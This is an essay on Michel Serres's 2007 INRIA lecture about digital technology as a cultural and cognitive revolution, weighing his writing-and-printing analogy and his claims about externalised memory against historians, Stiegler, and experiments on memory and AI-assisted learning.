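# Michel Serres's 2007 INRIA lecture on new technologies as a cultural and cognitive revolution

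## The lecture, its occasion and its circulation

"Les nouvelles technologies : révolution culturelle et cognitive" ("New technologies: a cultural and cognitive revolution") is a lecture that the French philosopher Michel Serres gave in Lille on 11 December 2007, at the fortieth-anniversary forum of INRIA, France's national research institute for computing. Serres drew on past revolutions to argue that digital technology is radically changing society. By past revolutions he usually meant the inventions of writing and printing. He had been making this argument for at least ten years and was still making it in 2018, the year before he died.

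Serres (1930–2019) was a philosopher and historian of science. According to the biography in Entitled Opinions' *Philosopher Michel Serres* (2008), the page for a radio programme on which he discussed the internet, he entered naval college in 1949 and the École normale supérieure in 1952, then served at sea as a naval officer and earned a doctorate on Leibniz in 1968. He taught with Michel Foucault at Clermont-Ferrand and Vincennes and later held a chair in the history of science at the Sorbonne. Stanford made him a full professor in 1984, and the Académie française elected him in 1990. The Wikipedia article *Michel Serres* credits him with more than 70 works. The French state created INRIA, which hosted the lecture, on 3 January 1967 as part of a plan to build up a national computer industry. It was first called IRIA. Griset, Cosnard and Ghallab (2007) write in *L'Inria a 40 ans* that the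 institute came close to abolition several times and later became the European pillar of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the web's technical standards.

### The forum in Lille

INRIA held its anniversary event, "Forum Informatique & Société", at the Lille Grand Palais on 10 and 11 December 2007. According to ERCIM News, the magazine of a European consortium of computing institutes, the organisers wanted to start a debate on society, measure how far computer science had come in forty years, explain why some technologies had succeeded, and look at what was coming. They also felt that the public used the results of computer science every day but knew little about the science.

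Michel Cosnard, INRIA's chief executive, gave a more anxious version in an interview for the anniversary supplement by Griset and colleagues. He said that computing had begun as a means of scientific calculation, but that calculation was now a small part of its use and society could no longer manage without computing. Since every piece of medical equipment contained software, he asked where the computer scientist's responsibility ended and the doctor's or the manufacturer's began. He wanted a national ethics committee for computing, and he complained that French secondary schools did not teach the subject. On the larger questions, he said, computer scientists needed the human and social sciences to help them understand what their field had done. This partly explains why a computing institute chose a philosopher to give its last invited lecture.

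The forum had four plenary lectures, with parallel sessions on science, the economy and society between them. The historians Alain Beltran and Pascal Griset and the scholar Philippe Breton had the opening slot, on the history of computing. The philosopher Bernard Stiegler had Monday evening, on the digital network as the origin of a new industrial model, and the computer scientist Roberto Di Cosmo had Tuesday morning. INRIA scheduled Serres for Tuesday from 14:00 to 15:00, though his talk may have run shorter or longer. ERCIM News reported that Serres "closed the forum". He was the last guest speaker, but the printed timetable gave the final hour to the host, Cosnard, on the prospects for research.

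Another speaker at the forum was more cautious about the word "revolution". In *Changement d'echelle dans les technologies de l'information et de la communication*, the written version of his talk from that same morning, Di Cosmo (2007) asks whether "Web 2.0", the fashionable name for sites whose users supply the content, was a revolution at all. He thought not, at least as software, because a web browser of 1993 already let its users edit distant pages and the other main ideas were at least ten years old too. The change was in scale. Between 1997 and 2007 the number of transistors on a processor rose from 10 million to over 2 billion, and the number of French homes with broadband rose from almost none to 14 million. Di Cosmo held that this increase in quantity had produced a qualitative change, whereas Serres emphasized the arrival of a new kind of object for handling information. The two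 views can both be true, but they imply different dates for the revolution, because on Di Cosmo's view very little happens until nearly everybody has the technology.

### Medium, faculty, externalisation

Serres's argument depends on a few terms. He defined the main one, *support*, most carefully in a lecture to Quebec college teachers on 16 October 1997. The journal *Horizons philosophiques* printed the lecture the following autumn as *Quelle sera l'organisation collégiale du XXIe siècle?* (Serres, 1998). A *support* is any object that does for information and communication what tools do for manual work. The nearest English word is "medium", and examples include clay tablets, parchment, printed books, blackboards and computers.

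Serres distinguished these technologies from other tools by the scale of energy they involve. Since the Neolithic, he said, nearly all technology had worked at the "hard" scale, where people crack nuts, move vehicles or set off bombs. Writing instruments were almost the only exception. They work at the "soft" scale, where they use tiny amounts of energy to move information. He thought historians had underestimated the effects of changes in soft technology because scientists had spent three centuries studying the laws of the hard scale and knew little about the soft one.

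Serres also illustrated what was special about the computer as a medium by recalling that, when he was a child, you could tell experts apart by their posture. The mathematician wore a grey smock and wrote signs on a blackboard, the astronomer got up at night to look through an instrument, and the doctor held a stethoscope to somebody's chest. By 1997 they all sat typing at a keyboard.

"Faculty" is an old philosophical name for a power of the mind. The faculties Serres discusses are memory, imagination (in the sense of forming images) and reason. He did not quite see them as permanent. In 1997 he spoke of the "so-called" faculties of the soul and said that they had always changed when a new medium arrived.

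"Externalisation" is the transfer of such a power, or of a bodily function, to an object outside the body. A shopping list is a simple example. Serres's favourite example was the essayist Montaigne, who owned a library of printed books and so no longer had to memorise their contents. In the 1997 text, Serres expressed the idea without using the noun when he spoke of a heavy faculty set down outside the head. In a late interview in *Les mutations du cognitif* (Abiteboul and Dowek, 2018), he used the verb, saying that memory was "externalised" with writing and printing, and that computing had continued the process.

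Serres's thesis is that when the medium changes, people hand over to it work that their minds used to do. What they know and how they think then change, and so do the institutions they built to store knowledge and pass it on. This happened with writing and again with printing, and it is happening now with computers. In the best short account of the Lille talk, *Retour sur le forum des 40 ans de l'INRIA*, Ledru (2008) wrote that Serres used the example of past revolutions to explain why the new technologies radically change society. This confirms the historical comparison and the conclusion. The steps in between are the ones Serres set out in 1997.

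After describing the first two changes of medium to the Quebec teachers, Serres asked whether the third was putting people in the same sort of crisis, and answered "Je le crois" ("I believe so"). He told them that he might be wrong, that he was waiting for their criticism, and that he had chosen to be optimistic. A thousand books had already been written lamenting what people were losing, he said, and he saw no need to add to them.

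### An argument at least ten years old

The Lille lecture followed the same structure as the one Serres gave in 1997 to open a congress of the Fédération des cégeps, the association of Quebec's colleges, which take students between secondary school and university. In the 1997 lecture, which runs to sixteen printed pages, Serres defined a medium, described the two earlier breaks, and then explained what is new in the third under three headings. The objective changes concern where knowledge is, the subjective ones concern the faculties, and the collective ones concern which way information flows between people. "Cultural" and "cognitive" in the Lille title seem to refer to much the same changes.

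He published the argument again within a year, in the September 1998 issue of *Le Monde de l'éducation*. Serres (2014), *La sociedad pedagógica*, the Spanish translation of that article, has the same series of media and the same three headings. The emphasis differs, because in the article he insisted that the new technology was both a complete break and the unavoidable result of very old traditions, and that people should have seen it coming. Three years later the comparison was familiar enough for a newspaper to introduce an interview with it. Le Monde's *Lo virtual es la misma carne del hombre* (2001), a Spanish version of an interview from 18 June of that year, begins by stating that the new technologies will affect most social practices, as writing and printing did. When the interviewer raised the complaint that life online cuts people off from reality, Serres replied with the example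 of Madame Bovary, who, bored in Normandy while her husband visits patients, makes love mostly in her imagination.

The talk most similar to the Lille lecture is one Serres gave in 2005 at the École Polytechnique, the engineering school outside Paris. Opinions Libres' *Exo-Darwinisme Numérique* (2007), a post on Olivier Ezratty's blog, summarises it. Ezratty published the post on 10 October 2007, two months before the forum, and recommended that readers spend an hour with the recording. By Ezratty's account, Serres described how people had moved one function after another out of their bodies and into technology, each time rising to a higher intellectual level. Serres called this exo-Darwinism, meaning human evolution that continues outside the body. In his main example, walking upright freed the hands to grasp, so the mouth no longer had to, and people began to speak.

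That story is also in the 1997 lecture, in the same order and with the same moral. So Serres reused his illustrations as well as his thesis for years, with different audiences. Ezratty was an admirer, but he complained that Serres did not mention the people technology leaves behind at every stage.

The 1997 text can therefore stand in, with some care, for the argument of 2007. It is in Serres's own words, whereas the Polytechnique summary is a blogger's, and it is easier to check line by line than an hour of speech. The versions from before and after the Lille lecture also agree with it. In 2018 Serres still told Abiteboul and Dowek that memory had moved into objects, that each stage had upset the sciences, and that imagination and reasoning were now changing too.

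But the text is evidence of what Serres thought in 1997, and only indirect evidence of what he said in Lille. He was speaking to Quebec teachers, and much of the lecture is about teaching. Some of it is also dated, such as his inclusion of CD-ROM publishers among the suppliers of knowledge. By Di Cosmo's figures, almost no French homes had broadband when Serres announced the break to the teachers, and 14 million had it when he spoke in Lille. His 1997 forecast could therefore be read as a description ten years later, with almost no change in wording. The early text also lacks some subjects he discussed at length in the 2018 interview, including rumours and false news on social networks, which he called a serious problem, and jobs that computing would destroy and not replace.

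### How the talk travelled

The talk was online within about seven weeks. On 31 January 2008 Sylvestre Ledru posted a notice about the forum on LinuxFr, a French news site for free software users, with links to videos and transcripts. According to Ledru, the plenary lectures were available on video and the parallel sessions only as sound recordings and transcripts. He singled out Serres, writing that he had won over the audience, and then mentioned Stiegler and Di Cosmo. His report is warm, but it gives only one person's view. The counters beside the links on his page show seven clicks for the anniversary site and eight for the recordings.

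The lecture found a more lasting place on Interstices, INRIA's popular science site, which gave it a page under its full title. Ezratty's post on the Polytechnique talk also links to Interstices, so the site's readers could find Serres there twice, on nearly the same subject. In June 2018 the bulletin of the Société informatique de France, the French computing society, reprinted the interview by Abiteboul and Dowek, which had first appeared on Binaire, a computing blog hosted by *Le Monde*. At the end, the two computer scientists told readers they could also listen to the "conférence lumineuse" (luminous lecture) that Serres had given for INRIA's fortieth anniversary, and a footnote gave the Interstices address.

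Serge Abiteboul and Gilles Dowek recommended the lecture more than ten years later, but both worked at INRIA in 2007, and the forum programme lists them for a Monday session on whether computing is a science. Their recommendation shows that the talk kept its reputation among French computer scientists, but not how far it reached beyond them.

Little is known about how widely the lecture circulated, and no reliable figure exists for how many people have watched or heard it. There seems to be no published translation, and a transcript is hard to find, even though transcripts of the forum's other sessions went online early. There is also no good evidence that anyone used the lecture to train teachers, although Serres had much to say to them. The closest case is a teaching sheet that Rondeau, in *Pourquoi dit-on « ordinateur » ?*, built around the transcript of a different lecture, which Serres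 gave on 29 January 2013 to open a programme of Paris universities and colleges. The general public is more likely to have met the argument in *Petite Poucette*, his 2012 book about the generation that grew up with the mobile phone. Abiteboul and Dowek describe the book as an immense publishing success.

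## How writing and printing are said to have remade society

In 1997, Serres told the Quebec teachers that so little was known about the "soft" scale of information that the only way to learn what a change of medium does to a society was to look at societies that had been through one. He said that two examples, writing and printing, would prove his point.

*Michel Serres*, a 2009 talk by the literary scholar Steven Connor, retells a parable from one of Serres's 1980s books about how a soft technology can do the work of a hard one. A crew can resurface a potholed road with tonnes of stone and a steamroller, but traffic then starts wearing it out again. Or somebody can put up a sign warning of roadworks, which takes almost no energy and makes drivers slow down, so that what is left of the road lasts longer. The sign works only if drivers can read it and usually obey signs. Much of the trouble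 with Serres's history comes from such conditions.

### The two lists

Serres said that writing ended prehistory in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of early farming land that includes Mesopotamia, though he admitted that this was true "almost by definition". Without writing, he said, there would have been no state, no city, no law of Moses, no formal proof, no science, no teaching and no stable trade. The prophets of Israel, who wrote, announced a single god among peoples who worshipped many. The Ionians, Greeks from what is now the west coast of Turkey, invented geometry, and philosophy came with it. Coinage dated from the same period, and Serres suggested that striking a design on a small metal disc was the first printing. Paideia, the Greek idea and practice of education, began at the same time, so he told the teachers that they were its children.

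Geometry's link to writing is the easiest to reconstruct. Serres counted the ruler and compass among writing instruments, along with the pen and the stylus, so for him a geometer's diagram was a kind of writing. He added in his 2001 interview with Le Monde that since the sixth century BC geometers had drawn circles on the ground while warning that the real circle was not there. The argument would be that people used to marks standing for absent things could reason about a figure nobody can draw, and could write down their reasoning for others to check. Serres did not spell this out, and went straight from the instruments to the science.

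Printing multiplied texts that had been few and hard to carry. Serres lists what followed as the Reformation, the physical sciences, the great voyages, the first big banks, the beginnings of European capitalism, and the writings of Erasmus, Rabelais and Montaigne on education. In *Petite Poucette*, a speech he gave the year before the book of that name, Serres (2011) repeated the last item and said that treatises on teaching had proliferated after printing. In half a sentence in 1997, he had also explained the rise of experimental physics, saying that experiments had been rare and became possible once books lightened the load on memory. Scholars who no longer had to memorize Aristotle had more attention to give to experiments.

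Serres argues by analogy that because writing and printing each upset religion, science, the economy and education, people should expect the same type of crisis from computers, a third change of medium, with complete losses and prodigious gains. In the Le Monde interview, he also said that printing had affected almost the same areas of society as writing, and that he expected social practices of that kind to change again. If the areas do overlap, he can predict which ones the third revolution will affect.

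Writing and printing are only two cases, and Serres chose them knowing how they had turned out. The blackboard is also a medium by his definition, but he attributed no revolution to it. In 2011 he also compared the present with the Neolithic, when people took up farming, and with the start of the Christian era, and he tied neither to a new medium. Great breaks and new media therefore do not always occur together, and the pattern is much looser than Serres made it sound in the lecture.

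### The dates

In *Seals and signs*, Kelley, Cartolano and Ferrara (2024) date the earliest numerical tablets of Mesopotamia to about 3500 BC and the first phase of its earliest script, proto-cuneiform, to about 3350 to 3200 BC. They warn that dating in this period is difficult, but an error of a century or two would not matter here. Serres dated the work of the Greek geometers from the sixth century BC, and the first coins appeared in Lydia, in western Turkey, late in the seventh century BC. Geometry and coinage therefore came more than 2,500 years after writing, about as long as the time between the first Greek geometers and the forum in Lille.

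Mesopotamian scribes did plenty of mathematics in between. Before 1600 BC they could work out the diagonal of a square very accurately, yet archaeologists have found no tablet with a Greek-style general proof. Serres most wanted writing to explain this kind of proof, but more than a thousand years of written mathematics had not produced it.

His best defence is that he meant the Greek alphabet. The Greeks adopted it in the eighth century BC, and geometry and coinage followed within about two hundred years. In 2011 he did place the dawn of paideia after the Greeks had learned "to write and demonstrate". I think this defence saves the Greek half of his list but not the other half, because the cities and states of the Fertile Crescent were thousands of years older than the alphabet. Serres used "writing" for two events and credited it with the results of both. The Phoenicians, from whom the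 Greeks took their letters, had an alphabet for centuries but left no geometry of proofs.

For the city and the state, the order of events may be the reverse. Uruk, where archaeologists found the first proto-cuneiform, was already one of the earliest cities in Mesopotamia, according to Antiquity's *Rolling back the origins of writing* (2024). Kelley and colleagues argue that administrative innovations laid the foundations for the script. Officials rolled engraved cylinder seals across wet clay, and some seal designs about moving vessels and textiles were forerunners of later written signs. On this account, people developed writing from tools they were already using to keep track of goods. Writing surely helped states grow afterwards, but the claim that there can be no state without writing is too strong, since the Incas governed millions of people with records kept on knotted cords. Serres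 could reply that a knotted cord is also a medium, which it is by his definition, but his claim would then be about record-keeping in general rather than writing.

The printing list is more accurate, though not throughout. Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450, before Luther's protest in 1517 and Galileo's experiments with rolling balls around 1600, so the order is right for the Reformation and for physics. But banks existed before printing. The Bardi and Peruzzi companies of Florence lent money to the king of England and collapsed in the 1340s, and the Medici bank opened in 1397. Portuguese captains were also working their way down the African coast before Gutenberg had printed anything. Printing therefore cannot have started banking or overseas exploration, though it helped later on. Columbus, for example, filled the margins of his printed geography books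 with notes.

Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century Chinese official and scholar, described how Bi Sheng made movable type out of baked clay in the 1040s, some four hundred years before Gutenberg. Nothing like the Reformation or experimental physics followed in China. Printers had good reason to make little use of the invention, because Chinese needs thousands of characters and carved wooden blocks were cheap and worked well. Block printing did accompany large changes in China, including the first government paper money and a wider circulation of books for the civil service examinations. A defender of Serres can fairly say that printing mattered there too, but it mattered for different things, so the changes he listed for Europe must owe a lot to European conditions.

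### Cause, condition or coincidence

How far the dates undermine Serres's argument depends on what he was claiming, and in 1997 his wording changed from one sentence to the next. He said only that coinage "dates" from the same period as writing and that philosophy "accompanied" the other novelties. His repeated "without writing, no…" makes writing a necessary condition. Of printing, he said that the change of medium "conditionna" (conditioned) the appearance of novelties that transformed the economy, the sciences and religion. A few lines later, he said that Greek mathematics and experimental physics "tinrent à" (depended on, or were due to) writing and printing. His strongest claim was that as soon as the medium changes, everything is overturned. That makes the new medium sufficient by itself, and the long delay in Mesopotamia and the case of China both count against it.

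Régis Debray made the objection in general terms at a conference on printing in Lyon in November 1998. Debray is a French philosopher who founded "mediology", the study of how the material means of transmission shape a culture. The published text, *Les révolutions médiologiques dans l'Histoire* (Debray, 2000), does not mention Serres, and the two men agreed about a good deal. Both thought that humans move their faculties one by one into objects, an idea Debray took from the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan. But Debray held that a technique is not enough to make a culture, just as the existence of books does not guarantee readers, and said that the Chinese counter-example proved it. Movable type needed paper, greasy ink, metalworking and university towns before it could do anything. People who predict the future from a device, he said, credit the device with all these outside conditions, as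 if by magic.

Debray also thought "revolution" was too dramatic a word, because new media start by imitating old ones. The first railway carriages were stagecoaches on rails, the first television studios were radio studios with a camera, and printed books took at least a century to stop looking like manuscripts. New media can also have opposing effects. Printing hardened the divisions between languages and nations but also created an international republic of scholars, and it served both sectarians and the tolerant. This is awkward for an optimist like Serres, who puts the Reformation on his list but leaves out the religious wars that followed.

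Serres believed that historians underrated information technology, while Debray believed that intellectuals overrated it because information is their trade, just as shoemakers tend to think that shoes make people walk. Debray thought scholars neglected transport, and he paired the wheel with writing, the caravel with the printing press and the railway with the telegraph. The caravel, a small ship that could sail well against the wind, certainly explains more about the Portuguese voyages than the press does. Serres's complaint about historians was not very consistent. In 1997 he said that they rarely took changes of medium into account, but in 2001 he told Le Monde that they commonly acknowledged writing's effects on the city, the state and law.

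The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein had already made the case for printing at length in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that print spread texts more widely than scribes could, made copies more uniform, and preserved texts better, because each new edition could correct the last one while repeated copying by hand tended to add mistakes. Her account of astronomy shows how this might work. In 1563 the young Tycho Brahe compared a meeting of Jupiter and Saturn in the sky with the predictions in printed tables. The older tables were off by about a month, and the newer ones, based on Copernicus, by days. Because he had both sets, he could see that both were wrong, and he spent his life collecting better observations.

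Eisenstein's explanation is better than the one Serres gave, because a historian can check which books an astronomer owned and what he did with them, whereas relief from memorising is hard to date or measure. She was also careful not to overstate her claim. She called the press one agent of change among several and treated it as a precondition of the Reformation, which had other causes in the state of the Church.

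Eisenstein's critics thought even this went too far. Anthony Grafton, reviewing the book in 1980, objected that she made the break with the age of manuscripts too sharp. Adrian Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), attacked the idea that print makes texts reliable. Early printed books were full of errors, pirates reprinted them freely, and readers often had no reason to trust what they bought. Johns argued that printers, booksellers and scholars had to build that trust over generations, through guild rules, licensing and personal reputation. Eisenstein's point about errata slips partly answers him. A printer who lists mistakes by page and line can send the same correction to hundreds of scattered readers, which no scribe could do because no two manuscripts have their words in the same places. But someone has to want to find the mistakes, and Johns argues persuasively that the press did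 not create that desire. His point is close to Debray's about readers.

Serres's claim holds up if it is limited to his own verb, "conditionna" (conditioned). Writing made long proofs and fixed laws much easier to produce and keep, and printing did the same for mass religious protest and for science that builds on shared data. Neither invention determined whether or when these things would happen. Cities, states, big banks and ocean voyages should come off the lists, at least as things that began with a new medium. Serres moved some way in this direction in the 2011 speech, where he called the new technologies only one variable among the ten or twenty he could name, alongside longer lives, the disappearance of the peasantry and the relief of pain. He also described the present as comparable to the Renaissance and yet "incomparable".

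The analogy is weaker as a result. If a new medium is a condition of great changes, computers make such changes possible, and the earlier cases give good reason to watch for them in science, religion, trade and teaching. But those cases do not show that the changes must come, or that the gains will outweigh the losses. They also suggest that such changes can take a long time. About 150 years passed between Gutenberg's press and Galileo's experiments, and the World Wide Web was less than twenty years old when Serres spoke in Lille.

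## What happens to the mind when its faculties move into objects

In 1997 Serres explained how a new medium is linked to a new science. People hand a mental function over to an object, stop exercising it and lose it, he said, which frees capacity they use to invent something new. To support this, he gave the Quebec teachers a story about prehistory, an example from the Renaissance and a picture of a headless saint, but little evidence in the ordinary sense.

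### From the hand to the mouth

Serres told the story in which standing upright freed the hands to grasp, and so freed the mouth to speak, though he said he did not know whether it was true. At each step he used the same phrase, "l'écrasante obligation" (the crushing obligation), first for carrying, then for catching things, and finally for remembering. Much of his case rests on describing a loss as relief from an obligation. In his account, people who complain that they are losing their memory should say instead that they no longer have to remember, which makes the same event sound like good news.

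By 2005 Serres was calling the process exo-Darwinism. Other animals adapt through changes to their bodies over many generations, while humans adapt by making and improving tools, and their bodies stay much the same. This is almost the reverse of the idea Ezratty raised at the start of his Opinions Libres post, where he wondered whether digital tools might eventually alter human DNA.

The story about standing up is therefore an odd illustration of the term. Grasping moved from the mouth to the hand, which is also part of the body, through millions of years of natural selection. This is ordinary Darwinism and can only be an analogy for what people later did with tools and books. Freeing the mouth is also not enough to produce speech. Chimpanzees pick fruit with their hands but do not speak, because speech also required changes in the brain. The freed organ is at most a condition for the invention,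 as the printing press was for the Reformation.

### Montaigne's shelves

Serres's main human example is Montaigne, who preferred a "tête bien faite" (a well-made head) to a "tête bien pleine" (a full one). Serres thought Montaigne could say this because his full bookshelves had relieved him of memorising, which left him free to spend his retirement shaping his mind. He could even leave the library and travel unburdened through southern Europe. Serres then extended the point to everybody with the example of a medieval student, who listened to lectures standing up with his hands behind his back and could repeat the whole course to a friend word for word seven or eight years later. Serres said that humanity lost its memory once printers turned the course into a chapter of a book.

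He gave no source for these students, and there is some evidence against his account. The anthropologist Jack Goody, in *The Interface Between the Written and the Oral* (1987), compared recordings of the Bagre, a long ritual recitation of the LoDagaa people in northern Ghana, and found the versions differed widely. Without a written text, nobody can check whether a long recitation is exact. Writing may therefore have made possible word-for-word memory on the scale Serres described, although he said people had been losing their memory ever since writing began.

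Montaigne's essays give Serres's argument more mixed support than Serres suggested. The famous phrase describes the tutor whom parents should choose for their child. In the same essay Montaigne writes that knowing by heart is not knowing, an idea he took from Seneca, who had separated remembering from knowing nearly fourteen centuries before Gutenberg. So the preference for judgement over memory predates printed books. But Montaigne's essay on liars contains a better argument for Serres than the one he used. Montaigne complains there that he has almost no memory, and adds that nature strengthened his other faculties as this one weakened. With a good memory, he thought, he would have relied lazily on other people's ideas. This is very close to Serres's sequence, except that Montaigne credits nature and does not mention his books.

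### The man without faculties

Serres said that with computers people were again losing their memory, "perhaps" their imagination to screens and images, and "perhaps" their reason to machines that calculate. He was still unsure about imagination in a later interview with Abiteboul and Dowek, where he asked whether people surrounded by online images were losing the ability to form their own or discovering another relation to images, and did not answer. On reasoning, he said only that some software solved problems that we could not.

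Serres's list surprisingly includes reason, which he thought of largely as a way to reduce how much we have to remember. The idea of a circle covers every round thing, and the concept of anguish covers all fears, so a person who has the concept need not remember every example. He told the teachers that losing reason frees us from the crushing obligation to gather examples under a concept. He left out a step, presumably that we no longer need to lighten the load on memory when a machine can store and find every example. But people also use concepts for cases they have not met yet. An engineer who wants to know whether a new kind of bridge will stand cannot find the answer in a complete record of existing bridges.

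Serres called the person whose faculties have moved into objects "l'homme sans faculté", the man without faculties. The phrase recalls *L'homme sans qualités*, the French title of Robert Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities*. Serres illustrated the idea with the martyrdom of Saint Denis, the bishop of Paris, from the *Golden Legend*, a medieval collection of saints' lives. After the executioners cut off his head, Denis bends down, picks it up and holds it in front of the crowd. Serres asked who, in Denis, was looking at the head. He answered that it was a subject that had become empty and transparent, and now held in its hands everything that used to fill it. In the same way, he said, we put our old head of reason, calculation, images and memory down on the desk, and the new one is hollow, light and at last available for invention.

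In the legend, Denis survives his beheading by a miracle. Serres needed invention to survive in the mind after memory, imagination and reason had gone, but he did not say why a machine could never take it too, or what a mind would invent with if it had lost the other three. He described the new subject as "unthinkable for the moment", which is honest but leaves the last step of his argument unexplained.

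It is uncertain how much of this he repeated in Lille. Neither Ledru nor ERCIM News' *INRIA celebrated 40 years of activity* mentions the faculties, Montaigne or Saint Denis. The word "cognitive" in the title suggests that the faculties came up. His 2005 Polytechnique talk included the story of the hands and the loss of memory to printing, so he was probably still using both two years later. Montaigne's shelves, the saint and the man without faculties can be safely quoted only from the 1997 source.

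### What happens to the freed capacity

Serres claims that people lose functions to objects and that they spend the freed capacity on invention. The first claim is easy to believe, because few people now know their friends' telephone numbers, and this makes the second seem better supported than it is. Somebody who no longer memorises numbers may write a symphony, watch more television or spend the time managing passwords, and we cannot infer which from the loss alone.

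Moving memory into objects may also free the mind less than Serres supposed. He treated memory as a burden, but people who already know a lot about a subject usually learn new facts about it more easily, and they notice a connection between two things only if they have both in mind. Mary Carruthers, in *The Book of Memory* (1990), describes medieval scholars who trained their memories in order to compose, by finding and recombining what they had stored. If she is right, those scholars relied on memory to invent, whereas Serres thought it had stood in the way of invention.

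Serres's evidence that losing memory frees people to invent was Renaissance physics and the recent growth of new sciences, which he said seemed to confirm his forecast. Both came from a small number of people, while the loss of memory was supposed to affect everyone. Serres partly acknowledged this when he compared progress to climbing a series of mountains. When a new mountain appears across the valley, those who reached the top of the old one must come all the way down before they can start on it, while those who never managed the first climb are already at the bottom and have a head start. This is how the scholars of the Sorbonne, crammed with memory, missed the Renaissance. In this image, the loss and the gain fall to different people, so the gain does little to compensate those who lost.

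Serres makes a more modest form of the second claim in the Polytechnique talk. Opinions Libres summarises him as saying that printing caused people to lose much of their memory but made them better at integrating knowledge, and that looking things up on Google does not excuse anyone from reading and absorbing what they find. On this account, the gain depends on the mental work people still do themselves.

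### Stiegler and the loss of know-how

The sharpest challenge to Serres's optimism comes from the writings of Bernard Stiegler, though he did not direct it at Serres in particular. Stiegler had spoken at the forum the evening before Serres, but by Ledru's account he talked there about free software and contribution. Like Serres, Stiegler starts from the upright posture that freed the hand, but in *Mémoire, technique et économie* he stresses that the hand could now make things as well as grasp them.

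*Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, an essay by Stiegler on the website of Ars Industrialis, the association he co-founded, describes what people lose when devices remember for them. Someone who loses a mobile phone discovers that he no longer remembers the numbers stored in it. A driver who uses satellite navigation gradually loses his own sense of the road, and Stiegler expected the system eventually to replace the driver altogether. He calls this loss proletarianisation. Marx had described workers whose skill passed into a machine, which they then merely served. Stiegler thought the same was now happening to consumers, who were losing the knowledge of how to live as well as how to work. While Serres gives the example of memory moving to a shelf in Montaigne's house, Stiegler describes it moving to industries that can organise it, control it and sell it back.

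Stiegler thought that people could not think at all without putting their thoughts outside themselves, and he had no wish to return to a time before writing. He supported this view with Plato's *Meno*, in which an uneducated slave boy solves a geometry problem with the help of a figure, which Stiegler pictures as a drawing in the sand. The boy's attention keeps slipping, but the drawing preserves each result while he works on the next. Stiegler called every such aid a *pharmakon*, Plato's word for a drug that can be a remedy or a poison. In an interview by Ballarini-Santonocito and Serres, *Entretien avec… Bernard Stiegler*, he said that people can treat Google as if it were the world or use the instrument to criticise the instrument.

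He also offered a reason why some aids are worse than others. Anyone who can read a book has also learned to write, at least a little, so readers can reply to what they read. Television viewers have no means of making the programmes they watch, and a machine decodes the programmes for them. This argument supports Serres's example of Montaigne, who had to study for years before he could use his library and then wrote a book of his own. It also suggests that the books freed Montaigne because he had already mastered the skill they required.

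Serres gave a reply of this kind to journalists, though not to Stiegler. In an interview reproduced in Compagnie Jean Balcon's *I Love Michel Serres* (2020), he said that television viewers slump like passengers, while someone at a computer is in the driver's position because they are typing. When the interviewers suggested that such quick access to information might harm reflection, he described his old journeys from south-western France to the national library in Paris. The train left at five in the afternoon and arrived at nine the next morning, and after queueing for an hour or two he might find that he had ordered the wrong book. He doubted that he had done much thinking on the train, and said that speed lets people bring more ideas together.

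Stiegler partly agreed, since he thought the internet had begun to turn receivers back into senders. The information scientist Alexandre Serres (2008), in *Bernard Stiegler*, found him too gloomy about television and sometimes too hopeful about the web, and suspected him of underrating how inventive users can be. But the comparison with drivers does not answer the objection, because Stiegler's motorist is actively driving and still forgetting how to find his way, since he is only following instructions. Michel Serres came closer to Stiegler in 2018, when he told Abiteboul and Dowek that all progress has a downside and that every means of communication is both the best and the worst of things.

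### Experiments on handing work to machines

Some of this can be tested by experiment. In his 2011 speech, Serres said that using the web does not excite the same neurons or areas of the cortex as using a book, but different brain activity would not by itself show a loss or a gain. In CNRS Le Journal's *Le numérique nous fait-il perdre la mémoire ?*, the neuropsychologist Francis Eustache said that being surrounded by superficial information from the internet exercises short-term memory at the expense of reflection on our past and future. This is an expert's opinion, and it contradicts the idea that the freed capacity goes to higher things.

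The best-known experiments appeared a few months after Serres's speech. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had 60 students type 40 trivia statements into a computer, for example that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half the students believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected erasure remembered more. In another experiment, about thirty students saw the computer file each statement in a named folder. They later recalled the right folder 49% of the time but only 23% of the statements, so they seemed to remember where to find the statements better than the statements themselves.

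Another experiment in the same paper suggested that hard questions make people think of computers, because students were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after trying to answer them. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large on average, and this was one of the eight that failed to replicate. The result about saving has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people do remember saved information less well, provided they have reason to think the saving is reliable.

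Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone tested something close to Serres's third step in *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015). Participants studied a file of words, saved it or closed it without saving, and then studied a second file. Those who had saved the first file remembered the second one better. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file was too short to interfere with learning the second. Saving information outside the mind can therefore free mental capacity for something else, though this experiment tested only memory for another list of words.

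Chatbots take over composition as well as storage. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write short essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no tool. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the chatbot group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, against 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The study measures memory for one's own essay, and people can be expected to forget sentences they did not compose. The search engine is closer to what Serres had in mind in 1997, and its users did as well on this measure as people with no tool.

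In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 programmers a task with an unfamiliar coding library and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without help, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the task only slightly faster, and that difference could have been due to chance. Some of its members spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up part of the time it saved them. Those who asked for explanations tended to score much better than those who had the assistant write the code. They chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions, but the pattern is what Stiegler would have expected.

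Harsh Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing invention, in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025). About 1,100 people did small creative tasks, such as thinking up unusual uses for an everyday object, and some had help from a language model in the early rounds. The help could raise their scores in those rounds. When everyone later worked alone, those who had been helped did no better than the rest, and in some conditions did worse. They had handed over part of the inventing, which Serres had assumed people would keep.

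These results are evidence against any quick or automatic gain, but weaker evidence against Serres's larger claim, because none of the studies spans a generation. The longest, on essays, ran for four months, and its participants had all learned to write before they used a chatbot. Serres's claim concerns people who never learn the old skills, and what they and their successors eventually invent. Judging by his example of printing and physics, it could take 150 years to find out.

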